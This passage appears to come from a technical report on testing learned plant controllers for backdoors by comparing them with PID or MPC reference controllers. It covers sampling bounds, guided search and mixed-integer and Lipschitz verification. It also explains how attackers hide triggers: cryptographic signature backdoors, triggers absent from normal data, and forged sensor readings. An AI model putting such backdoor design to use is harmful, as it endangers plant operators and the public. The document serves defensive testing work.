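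A high threshold makes backdoors harder to detect. Suppose the learned controller regularly diverges by 0.6 at night, when it fills the tank on cheap electricity, and by no more than 0.15 during the day. A single threshold for all hours will be near 0.6, so a backdoor that shifts the pump by 0.5 at noon will go undetected. Separate thresholds for day and night would catch it, though each would require its own independent data.

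The tester can also reduce false alarms by requiring a divergence to last. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system after a preset delay if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Yu and colleagues similarly wait for five consecutive steps above the threshold before they override an action. They found that a shorter wait led to premature corrections and a much longer one to late corrections. Their detector separated clean from backdoored policies in four Atari games with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it measures departures from the policy's own clean behaviour, not from a classical controller. The right delay for a plant depends on the equipment. Running a pump at the wrong speed for five seconds has little effect on a large tank, but opening the wrong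 valve for that long may ruin a batch of chemicals.

None of these thresholds limits what an attacker can do, because an attacker picks the trigger and the quantile describes only readings that arise in normal operation. Qin and colleagues make the same distinction. For inputs that someone may manipulate, they use a stricter definition based on the worst-case divergence, which is the largest divergence anywhere in a stated set of plant states.

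## Choosing which plant states to test

A controller can receive far more plant states than anyone can test. Twelve sensors with ten distinguishable values each allow a trillion combinations. A tester can take states from four sources, each of which exposes different triggers: the plant's history, simulated runs, random draws over the whole sensor range, and combinations of readings that only a forged sensor could produce.

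### Where test states come from

The plant's logs are the easiest source of states to test. Every state in them occurred, so the reference controller has a sensible action there, and operators can often explain a large divergence from memory. But an attacker has good reason to keep the trigger out of ordinary operation, because a backdoor that activated often would soon be noticed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if a backdoored model is to be as accurate as a clean one, triggered inputs must have vanishing density in ordinary data. A longer log therefore helps little, since another year mostly repeats the same conditions. The Daze attack goes further and requires that no triggered state is a normal one.

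Simulated rollouts reach states that are missing from the logs. The tester starts a simulated plant from a logged state, lets the learned controller run it for a day or a week, and stores every state the plant passes through. The tester then does the same with the reference controller, because the plant will pass through those states if operators ever switch back to that controller. Rollouts that start from a disturbance, such as a failed pump or a burst main, reach states further from normal operation under both controllers.

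In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues choose states this way for agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program searches for a run that completes the level, backtracking whenever a move leads to certain failure. The states it backtracks to are one move from certain failure, so the testers start the agent in those states and in states slightly before or after them. They also mutate and recombine the successful run to get starting points throughout the level. For a plant, the equivalent of a backtracking state would be the last state from which some action can still prevent an overflow.

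Uniform sampling draws each reading independently from the sensor's full range. It does not depend on anyone's idea of normal operation, but most of the combinations it produces cannot occur. For a boiler, it can pair a water temperature of 20 degrees with full steam pressure, a state no boiler will ever be in. The share of plausible draws shrinks quickly as variables are added. If each of ten readings is plausible in only half of its range once the others are fixed, one draw in 1,024 is plausible.

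Stratified sampling distributes the tests more evenly across plant states. The tester divides the range of a few important variables into bands and draws the same number of states from each combination of bands, so that a rare case, such as high demand at four in the morning, is tested as much as a common one. A simple physical check can then discard impossible states, such as those where the tank's level rises faster than the pump could fill it.

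However, that check also discards triggers that an attacker could deliver by overwriting a sensor's signal. The controller receives only numbers, and a forged signal can show a rising level while the pump is off and the outflow is high. The tester should therefore keep the impossible states as a separate test set. The tester can build this set, for example, by varying only the sensors that an outsider might reach, a few at a time, and taking the other readings from the logs. The reference controller still returns an action for such a state, so the tester can compute the divergence. In a rollout, the simulated plant cannot start in an impossible state, so it has to start in a real one while the controllers receive the false readings.

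### The chance of hitting a trigger region

Suppose that one random draw lands in the trigger region with probability $p$. It misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance, $(1-p)^n$ must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

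because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often to repeat an action whose outcome is random. To see an outcome of probability 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, they need 22 repetitions. The average wait for the first hit is shorter, at $1/p$ draws, as Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, also derives.

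If the backdoor acts when each of $k$ variables lies within a particular tenth of its range, then $p$ is $0.1^k$. The table also gives the computing time, based on measurements in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018). The network took 3 milliseconds per state, and the MPC controller took 0.71 seconds. A PID formula takes almost no time.

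| Variables in the trigger | $p$ | States for a 95% chance | Time with a PID reference | Time with an MPC reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.1 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 | 9 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 6 | 0.000001 | about 3 million | 2.5 hours | 25 days |

Only the variables that the trigger uses count towards $k$. If a controller reads 30 sensors and the trigger depends on three of them, 3,000 random states are still enough, even though the tester does not know which three. A grid with ten evenly spaced values per variable needs 1,000 points to cover three variables and is certain to hit a trigger of this width, but a grid over all 30 sensors would need $10^{30}$ points. An attacker who knew the spacing could also fit a slightly narrower trigger between the points.

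The tester detects the backdoor in a triggered state only if the two controllers' outputs differ by more than the threshold. Suppose the backdoor runs the pump at full speed, and the reference controller would do almost the same in 40 per cent of the triggered states. The effective $p$ is then 60 per cent of the original, and the tester needs two-thirds more samples.

By the same formula, if $n$ samples contain no hit, then $p$ is at most about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 samples without an unexplained divergence, the bound is 0.0003. This rules out a trigger that depends on three variables if its region is wider than about 7 per cent of the range in each, but the samples could still have missed a trigger that depends on six variables and has a region as wide as 25 per cent of the range in each.

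The bound holds only for the distribution from which the samples came. If the 10,000 states are a random selection from the logs, the tester has learned that a backdoor acts in at most 3 in 10,000 states of that kind. At one reading a minute, this still allows an activation every two or three days. The bound does not cover forged readings, because the attacker decides when to send those. Srivastava's definitions account for this difference by using one trigger probability for the test and a separate, larger one for deployment. Testers should also not pool samples from different sources. A test with 9,000 logged states and 1,000 uniform ones gives a bound of 0.003 for the uniform distribution, ten times the bound that 10,000 uniform states would give.

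### Validating a learned copy of an MPC controller

In 2018, Hertneck and colleagues trained a network to imitate a slow MPC controller so that it could serve as a faster replacement. They used random sampling to compare the network with the original controller. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes theirs as the first framework to give statistical guarantees for such a network. Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one action, the coolant flow.

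The MPC controller was designed to tolerate any error in its action up to 0.0051, about 0.25% of the coolant range. If the network's action stays within this bound of the MPC action throughout a run, the reactor remains stable and within its limits. Each test run started from a random state, and the network controlled the reactor until it was close to its target. The MPC action was also computed at every step, and the run passed if the two actions never differed by more than this bound.

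Let $\mu$ be the true probability that a run passes and $\tilde\mu$ the share that passed among $N$ runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values, limits how far apart the two can be:

$$P\big(\lvert\tilde\mu-\mu\rvert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed. At 99 per cent confidence, the margin of error $\varepsilon$ is 0.0087, so the true pass rate is at least 99 per cent, which was the goal. The whole procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

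Each run counts as one sample, however many steps it contains, and the starting states are drawn independently, unlike successive readings in a plant's log. But this type of validation can succeed even when the controller has a backdoor. About 45 of the runs failed. Hertneck and colleagues didn't need to find out why, because their target allowed for failures, but someone looking for a backdoor would have to examine every failed run.

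Hoeffding's inequality also requires many runs when failures should be extremely rare. To show a pass rate of 99.99 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need about 265 million runs, even if none of them failed. The 2023 review mentions a later application in which the criterion was hard to meet at high probability levels, although the controller worked well in practice. If the tester accepts no failures, the formula from the previous section requires far fewer runs. For example, 459 consecutive passes are enough to show a 99 per cent pass rate at 99 per cent confidence.

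The guarantee covers starting states drawn uniformly from the feasible set, the states where the MPC problem has a solution. This set can be much smaller than the sensor range. For the reactor, only 1.6 million of the about 2.56 million points in the training grid were feasible. The MPC controller returns no action in infeasible states, so a tester who uses MPC as the reference needs a second reference, such as a PID loop, for those states. Otherwise the test leaves out the abnormal readings that an attacker would prefer.

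The reactor example also shows how much the test depends on the choice of reference controller. Hertneck and colleagues compared the network with a linear-quadratic regulator, a simpler classical controller based on a linear model of the plant. From one starting state, the two began at opposite ends of the coolant range, the largest possible divergence. The regulator's run had more than three times the control cost of the network's. A tester with only the regulator as a reference would have raised the strongest possible alarm about a sound controller.

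*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applied an improved form of the check to a robot arm. It uses statistics because guaranteeing a fixed error for every state is difficult, especially with deep networks. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) is closer to what a tester needs when the learned controller ought to differ from the classical one. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to whether each run is stable and stays within the plant's limits, so the learned controller does not have to imitate anything.

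### Searching for large divergences

Instead of drawing states blindly, a tester can use each result to choose the next state. Fuzzing keeps a pool of states, changes some of them slightly at random and retains the changes that look promising, here those that increase the divergence. Evolutionary search works with a whole population and also combines pairs of good states. If the tester has the network's weights, the gradient of the scaled action gap $d$ shows how to change every reading at once:

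$$s_{\text{new}} = s + h\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s\, d(s,m)\big)$$

where $h$ is a small step. Without the weights, the tester can estimate the gradient by changing one reading at a time, which takes about 30 extra queries per step for a controller with 30 inputs.

Guided search can find failures in far fewer runs than random testing when it has records of earlier failures. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2021), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a car's braking controller in simulation and looked for initial conditions in which it failed. Random testing took 30,298 runs on average to find a failure, about twice the 15,000 runs used for training. The ten random searches ranged from 518 to 131,188 runs, so a tester who stopped after 15,000 would often have concluded that the controller was safe. Two guided methods that used records of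 failures during training needed 24 and 6 runs on average. A tester looking for a backdoor usually doesn't have such records, because the supplier holds them, and a backdoor doesn't have to be near ordinary training failures.

Maximising divergence can also trap the search in states where the controllers differ for a good reason. If a sound learned controller fills a tank at night, when electricity is cheap, the search will quickly find those night-time states, where the divergence is large but legitimate, and stay there. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes one remedy, which is to divide the test cases into cells according to the behaviour they cause and keep only the most difficult case in each cell. A plant tester could define the cells by hour and tank level, and keep the state with the largest divergence in each. In a small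 version of Space Invaders, the 2,500 most difficult cases overall led to only 2.3 different observations per case, compared with about 31 when cells were used. In Breakout, a simpler game, the cells brought no improvement.

Betten and colleagues mainly wanted to build a test suite that works for any policy. They ran 15 trained policies from each candidate state and selected the states that at least one policy survived and many did not. A plant owner could rerun a fixed set of such demanding states after every retraining. At least one policy survived in about 40 to 90 per cent of the candidates, depending on the game and how the candidates were generated, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others were impossible to survive. A tester can still compute the divergence in a hopeless state, but comparing costs from there reveals little. The suite should also stay secret, since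 a supplier who knows the states can train the backdoor to stay inactive in all of them.

### Prior Random Testing

Guided search depends on a useful signal, but the signal is often poor for a well-trained agent that earns high rewards almost everywhere. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) examined this problem in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method, Prior Random Testing, does not use rewards. It spreads the tests evenly and starts where the task is most difficult, by default at the edges of the input range.

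The program chooses each new test one variable at a time, picking the value farthest from its nearest earlier test. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The edge at 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away, so the next value is close to 1 and the one after that is close to 0.5. With several variables, the program starts with the one that has the largest unexplored interval, keeps only the earlier tests near the chosen value, and repeats the procedure for the remaining variables. If the difficult cases lie in the middle of the range, the user can supply a mapping that moves the priority there.

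Lin and colleagues tried it on four simulated control tasks with agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzing programs, and QD is an evolutionary search that also rewards variety.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
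| Cart Pole (balancing a pole) | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid (walking robot) | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random sampling. The random sampling results roughly match the $1/p$ rule, which gives 442 tests for Cart Pole, based on 226 failures per 100,000 tests. In the Humanoid task, which has 47 input variables, Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant.

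The reward-guided methods were often no better than chance, and on Cart Pole they were several times worse. Every successful Cart Pole run earns the same reward, so the reward cannot show which one came closest to failing. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings from the centre of the range earn low rewards and lead the search to the wrong place. Mountain Car is the exception because low rewards surround its failures. MDPFuzz found one after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful tests it needs beforehand.

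Most failures formed blocks in the difficult regions, regardless of the agent's training algorithm, but some were isolated points elsewhere. An attacker can put a trigger wherever they choose, so prioritizing difficult regions may not help find a backdoor. The method's even coverage is still useful, and because the method does not search for large divergences, it cannot get stuck on legitimate ones.

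*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that makes such experiments easier to set up. Simulators for reinforcement learning normally have one function that resets the simulation and another that advances it by a step. Gimitest runs the tester's code before and after each function, so the tester can set a starting state that the simulator does not normally offer, falsify a reading before it reaches the policy, and record every action.

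Gross and colleagues tested a publicly available lunar lander policy with random, evolutionary and fuzz search. The evolutionary and fuzz searches, which are guided, found tight clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when a force pushed the craft down and to the right. A tester who used only one method would have reached different conclusions about the policy. Their tool can't yet run tests in parallel, which matters when a test needs three million states, and they have not studied environments that depend on outside simulators, as many plant models do.

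### Triggers without a slope

A search can follow the divergence towards a trigger only if the divergence begins to rise before the search gets there. In the simplest model of a backdoor, the network behaves normally everywhere outside the trigger region $T$:

$$d(s) = d_0(s) + A\cdot\mathbf{1}[s\in T]$$

Here $d_0$ is the legitimate divergence, $A$ is the amount that the backdoor adds, and the last factor is 1 inside $T$ and 0 outside. The second term is constant outside $T$, so its gradient there is zero. A search that starts outside $T$ therefore follows only the gradient of $d_0$, which may not lead to $T$.

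Real networks are usually continuous, so there is some transition at the edge of the trigger, and its width strongly affects how many starting points the search needs. For the trigger that covers a tenth of the range in each of six variables, if the divergence starts to rise a further tenth of the range away on every side, the region with a usable slope covers $0.3^6$ of the space, or about 0.0007. About 4,100 random starting points then give a 95 per cent chance that at least one lies on the slope, compared with 3 million for a direct hit. If the transition is only a hundredth of the range wide, the search needs about a million starting points and loses most of its advantage. A network that reacts partially when only two or three of the six readings match is easier to catch, because the search can find the readings one after another.

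Srivastava proves that if a random function scatters the triggered inputs so that each input is triggered with probability $p$, then $n$ queries hit one with probability at most $np$, even if the tester uses all previous answers to choose each query. When $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting one. Previous answers don't help because a miss gives no information about other inputs. A compact trigger region is a less extreme case, since one hit at least shows the tester where to look for others.

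### Backdoors that no efficient query can find

An attacker can use cryptography to make the trigger impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The attacker adds a routine to the finished model that treats one part of the input as a message and checks whether another part is a valid signature for it. If the signature is valid, the routine replaces the model's output with whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged. The attacker can activate the backdoor from any input by changing the few bits that hold the signature.

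They prove that a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure and that queries can't reveal it. Let $h$ be the clean model, $\tilde h$ the backdoored one, and $A$ any efficient test that sends inputs to a model and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$\big\lvert \Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1] \big\rvert \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

where $n$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the signature, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The proof covers models with a continuous output between −1 and 1, the usual form of a controller's action. A classical reference controller does not help the tester here, because any test can include the reference's formula as part of $A$.

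The theorem depends on several conditions. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, as most of modern cryptography does. The attacker must be able to alter the model itself. The tester must rely on queries alone, since someone who inspects the network may well notice the verification routine, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. (They also describe a backdoor that survives full inspection, but only for special networks with one hidden layer and random weights.)

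The input must also be long enough to hold a signature. A controller that reads 20 sensors at 16 bits each receives 320 bits, too few for the widely used Ed25519 signature, which has 512. If it receives the last four readings from each sensor together, it has 1,280 bits, which is more than enough. The attacker must also control the exact digits that reach the network, so rounding the readings first would damage the signature. With 32 levels per sensor, the 20 readings carry only 100 bits. That is still enough for a simpler secret check on 40 bits, which a random input passes about once in a trillion times. At 3 milliseconds per state, random testing would take about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an input that passes.

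One way round the theorem is to remove a backdoor without detecting it, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows is sometimes possible. If the correct function is linear, then $f(x) = f(x-u) + f(u)$ for any $u$. The defender can therefore query the model at two random-looking points, $x-u$ and $u$, and add the results, which avoids querying it at $x$, where the attacker may have placed a trigger. Repeating this with different $u$ and combining the answers in a way that resists outliers gives a reliable value. The method needs only queries, but the correct function must be close to linear, polynomial or otherwise simple. A learned controller that switches between day and night operation is hardly that simple, and a classical controller could probably replace one that is nearly linear.

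*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defence is exactly as hard as learning the function if computing power is unlimited. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to include functions whose workings are hidden.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through its training labels. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn never gets into the model. The result concerns reconstructing the rule once examples are available, so it does not help a defender find the first trigger.

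For a plant owner, the result suggests that the danger depends on what the attacker controls. A supplier who delivers the finished network can build in a signature check. Someone who only poisons the simulator is more like Kaneko's attacker, but corrupts the results of actions instead of labels. This attacker probably has to use a pattern that the network can learn in training, though the pattern can still be very small. A region that covers one tenth of the range of each of six variables is simple enough to learn, but random testing needs about three million states to have a good chance of hitting it.

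## Computing the largest divergence instead of sampling it

Random sampling can miss a small trigger region, and a guided search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the largest. A tester who has the network's weights can instead use an optimisation solver to find the state with the largest divergence in a chosen set and prove that it is the largest.

### Turning the search into a mixed-integer program

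Let $S$ be a box of plant states, given by a lower and an upper limit for each reading. The worst-case divergence is the largest scaled action gap $d$ in the box:

$$D = \max_{s\in S}\ d(s)$$

If the reference controller has a memory, its integrator value becomes one more variable, limited to the range in the plant's logs. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) showed how to write this problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

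Most of a neural network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear. The exceptions are its units. The most common type, the ReLU, passes on its input $a$ if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise, so its output is $z=\max(0,a)$. If $a$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, one binary variable $\beta$ and four constraints describe the unit exactly:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le a-L(1-\beta),\qquad z\le U\beta$$

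Suppose $L$ is −3, $U$ is 5 and $a$ is 2. With $\beta=1$, the constraints require $z$ to be at least 2 and at most 2, so $z$ is 2. With $\beta=0$, they require $z$ to be at least 2 and at most 0, which is impossible. The solver must therefore set $\beta=1$, which gives the correct output. A network with 100 units needs 100 binary variables.

A PID formula is a weighted sum too, and the clip that keeps its output within the pump's limits is equivalent to two ReLU units. An MPC controller is harder to include because its action is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. If the plant model and the constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the tester can replace that inner problem with its optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. These give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution.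 Either the constraint has some slack and $\lambda_i$ is zero, or the slack is zero and $\lambda_i$ may be positive. One binary variable per constraint expresses this choice, with $M$ a sufficiently large number:

$$0\le\lambda_i\le M\beta_i,\qquad 0\le \text{slack}_i\le M(1-\beta_i)$$

For example, suppose an MPC controller minimises $\tfrac12(u-1.2)^2$, but the pump speed $u$ cannot exceed 1. The remaining optimality condition is $u-1.2+\lambda=0$. With $\beta=0$, $\lambda$ is zero and $u$ would have to be 1.2, which exceeds the limit. With $\beta=1$, the slack is zero, so $u$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The only action that satisfies all the conditions is therefore $u=1$, which is the action the MPC controller would take.

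The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose answer is an upper bound on $D$. Then it splits the problem into two cases, with one variable fixed at 0 or 1, computes a bound for each, and repeats this for further variables. It drops a case as soon as its bound is no higher than a divergence already found. When no cases remain, the largest divergence found is the largest in the box. A tester can check this value by feeding the state that produced it to both controllers. If the tester stops the solver early, the current upper bound still holds.

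This search silently omits states where the MPC problem has no solution, because no values satisfy the conditions there. As with sampling, these states need a second reference, such as a PID loop.

The method has a precedent in infrastructure. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) computes the largest difference between a neural network's predicted generator settings and the optimal ones, as a share of each generator's limits. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a survey, lists certifying an approximate controller's maximum error as a common verification problem.

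### The DC-DC converter

Schwan and colleagues tried the method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one direct voltage into another by rapidly turning a switch on and off. The plant state consists of current and voltage, and the action is the duty cycle, the share of time that the switch is on. The duty cycle lies between 0 and 1, so a difference in duty cycle is already a scaled action gap. The reference was an MPC controller that planned ten steps ahead, and the network learned to imitate it from 5,000 states drawn uniformly from the region where the MPC problem has a solution. One of the network's layers solves a small optimisation problem instead of using ReLU units. The program represents this layer by its optimality conditions, as it does the MPC controller.

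The worst-case divergence was 0.24, almost a quarter of the actuator's range, at a current of 0 and a voltage of 6.79. This point is close to a corner of the permitted region, in which the current runs from 0 to 0.2 and the voltage from 0 to 7. The divergence occurred even though nobody had planted a backdoor and the network was trained only to copy the reference. This kind of training reduces the average error, and a small corner contributes very little to that average.

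A divergence of 0.24 in a remote corner is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The converter's controller was sound. Schwan and colleagues proved separately that it stabilises the linear model of the converter, and on a real prototype it brought the voltage to its target in 2.33 milliseconds without breaking any limit. The maximum also doesn't show how large the divergent region is, since it would be 0.24 whether the network diverged that far in a single state or in a tenth of the box.

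### When a small divergence guarantees stability

A sufficiently small worst-case divergence guarantees that the plant stays stable. Suppose the plant follows the linear model $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$. Under the learned controller,

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+B\,\pi(x_k)=Ax_k+B\big(\rho(x_k)+w_k\big),\qquad w_k=\pi(x_k)-\rho(x_k)$$

The plant behaves as if the reference controller were running and a disturbance $w_k$ were added to its action. Engineers can design an MPC controller to tolerate such disturbances up to a stated size. One design, tube MPC, plans with slightly tightened limits and uses a simple feedback law to keep the real plant in a narrow tube around the plan. If the worst-case divergence is no larger than the disturbance the reference tolerates, the plant also stays within its limits under the learned controller and settles in a small region around the target. To reach the target exactly,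 the controller in the theorem switches to a linear law inside that region.

For the converter, Schwan and colleagues designed a tube MPC controller that tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle. They trained a second network, with two layers of 50 ReLU units, to imitate it and computed a worst-case divergence of 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the guarantee holds. Hertneck and colleagues used the same principle for their reactor but checked the bound by sampling, so their guarantee held only with a certain probability.

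Under this condition, no trigger inside the box can move the action beyond the tolerance. The backdoor described earlier, which added 3 per cent to the pump speed until the tank overflowed, would fail against a robust reference that tolerates 10 per cent, because the reference would lower its command as the tank level rose and the learned controller would have to follow within 3 per cent.

However, the theorem assumes that both controllers read the true plant state, so it does not protect against forged readings. A backdoor within the tolerance can also waste energy without endangering the plant.

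A network can fail the condition and still be stable, as the first converter network was with a divergence of 0.24. Fabiani and Goulart (2021) derived a similar test in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, which also limits how quickly the divergence may change near the target. They point out that a network can fail this test too and still behave well. When Schwan and colleagues applied it to a small standard problem, the rate of change was generally orders of magnitude above the limit, even for networks that they could prove stable in another way.

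### Access, network type and computing time

The calculation requires the weights of the network actually running in the plant, and the supplier may refuse to provide them. It is exact only for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU units, but many controllers use smooth units such as tanh.

An MPC reference must also have a linear plant model, because with a nonlinear model a point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being the best solution. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains this limitation and searches for the worst case over all points that satisfy the conditions anyway, but it studies the MPC controller itself and not a network that replaces it. In a comparison with a learned controller, the solver could pick a point that the real MPC controller would never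 return, so the result might overstate the divergence. A PID reference avoids the problem because it contains no plant model.

Computing time is often the main constraint. Schwan and colleagues found that it grows exponentially with the number of units. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, tried to reduce it by tightening the bounds $L$ and $U$. If these are too loose, the relaxed problem, which lets the binary variables take fractional values, gives a poor upper bound on the largest divergence, and the solver can discard few cases. Interval arithmetic gives valid but loose values for $L$ and $U$ almost instantly, while solving a small mixed-integer program for each unit gives exact ones.

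Their plant had four state variables and two actions, and the MPC reference had a nine-step horizon. They trained 100 networks of each shape, all with 60 ReLU units, and gave the solver up to an hour for each. The average times cover only the networks that the solver finished with every type of limit they tried.

| Network | Limits on each unit | Solved within an hour | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
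| Six layers of 10 units | Interval arithmetic | 67 of 100 | 1,238 seconds |
| Six layers of 10 units | Exact | 73 of 100 | 885 seconds |
| One layer of 60 units | Interval arithmetic | 19 of 100 | 2,173 seconds |
| One layer of 60 units | Exact | 25 of 100 | 1,820 seconds |

Even with the best limits, the solver failed on three quarters of the wide networks, although 60 units is small for a controller. Sosnin and Tsay attribute much of the computation to the MPC controller's optimality conditions. This is supported by another of their experiments, which left the MPC controller out of the program and computed how far the plant could move in four steps under the same kinds of network. The solver finished all 100 wide networks, in under 80 seconds on average. A PID reference adds only two binary variables per actuator, so it should make the comparison much faster to compute.

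Newer software avoids the binary variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to prove a statement such as "the divergence is below 0.3" for every state in a box. It encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines and combines these into a bound on the final result. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of small boxes at once. A tester can narrow down the worst-case divergence by repeating the test with different thresholds.

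This program accepts tanh and sigmoid units as well as nonlinear plant models. It also accepts a clipped PID formula, because the formula consists of sums, minima and maxima. An MPC reference is harder to encode because its action comes from solving an optimisation problem rather than from a fixed sequence of operations. For boxes with many sensors, the program may still need too many splits and return "unknown".

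Neither approach is likely to work against the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because a solver that found its trigger would in effect have forged a digital signature. If a calculation runs out of time, the controller may therefore still contain a backdoor.

### Covering the box with a grid

A tester can also get a bound for every state from a finite number of comparisons, if neither controller's output can change too quickly. A function has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Suppose every state in the box lies within a distance $\delta$ of some grid point, and the two controllers differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$ at the grid points. Between a grid point and the nearby state, the network's action changes by at most $L_\pi\delta$ and the reference's by at most $L_\rho\delta$. Alsmeier, Theiner and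 colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, add these up to obtain

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\rho(s)\rVert\ \le\ (L_\pi+L_\rho)\,\delta+\varepsilon_0$$

The difficulty is the number of grid points. In $d$ dimensions, the centre of a grid cell with sides of length $h$ is $h\sqrt d/2$ from the nearest corner. If each variable has a range of $R$, the grid needs about

$$\left(\frac{R\sqrt d}{2\delta}\right)^{d}$$

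points. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, worked through a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations, each with a range of 0.4. They wanted a bound of 0.05, or 10 per cent of the action's range. The Lipschitz constants were 3.15 for the MPC controller and 3.5 for the network, and they allowed an error of 0.01 at the grid points, so $\delta$ had to be 0.04 divided by 6.65, or 0.006.

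The formula gives about 20 million points for the whole box, but the computation needed only 6,417,883 because the MPC controller works in only about a third of the box. Computing the reference actions takes about 37 hours, at an average of 20.7 milliseconds per MPC solution. With six variables, the same spacing would require about 290 billion points. The bound is also loose, since the largest divergence in 16,000 evaluations during simulated runs was only 0.00086.

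This method still needs the network's weights. A tester who estimates the network's Lipschitz constant from samples will miss the steep edge of a small trigger region. With the weights, the tester can calculate a safe upper limit by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Alsmeier and colleagues kept this product below 3.5 by adjusting the weights during training, but they estimated the MPC controller's constant from 10,000 points, so the bound is not fully rigorous. For a PID loop, the constant can be calculated from the gains.

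A low Lipschitz constant also makes it harder to hide a narrow trigger. In the reactor, the action has a range of 0.5 and the constant is 6.65, so the state must move by at least 0.5/6.65, or 0.075, for the two controllers to go from agreement to opposite ends of that range. That distance is almost a fifth of the range of one concentration. Any such backdoor would therefore have a broad slope around it, which random tests or a gradient search could find much more easily. A plant owner could require the supplier to provide a certified upper limit on the constant.

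### Controllers that are meant to differ

These calculations suit a network that is meant to copy its reference. For a controller installed because it acts differently, the largest divergence is usually a legitimate one, such as filling the tank at night. Finding the maximum then exposes a backdoor only if the backdoor causes a larger divergence than any legitimate difference.

The remedy is to subtract the explained part of the difference before maximising. Let $g_i(s)$ be the difference that the known legitimate reasons predict for actuator $i$. The solver then maximises

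$$r(s)=\max_i\frac{\lvert\pi_i(s)-\rho_i(s)-g_i(s)\rvert}{u_i^{\max}-u_i^{\min}}$$

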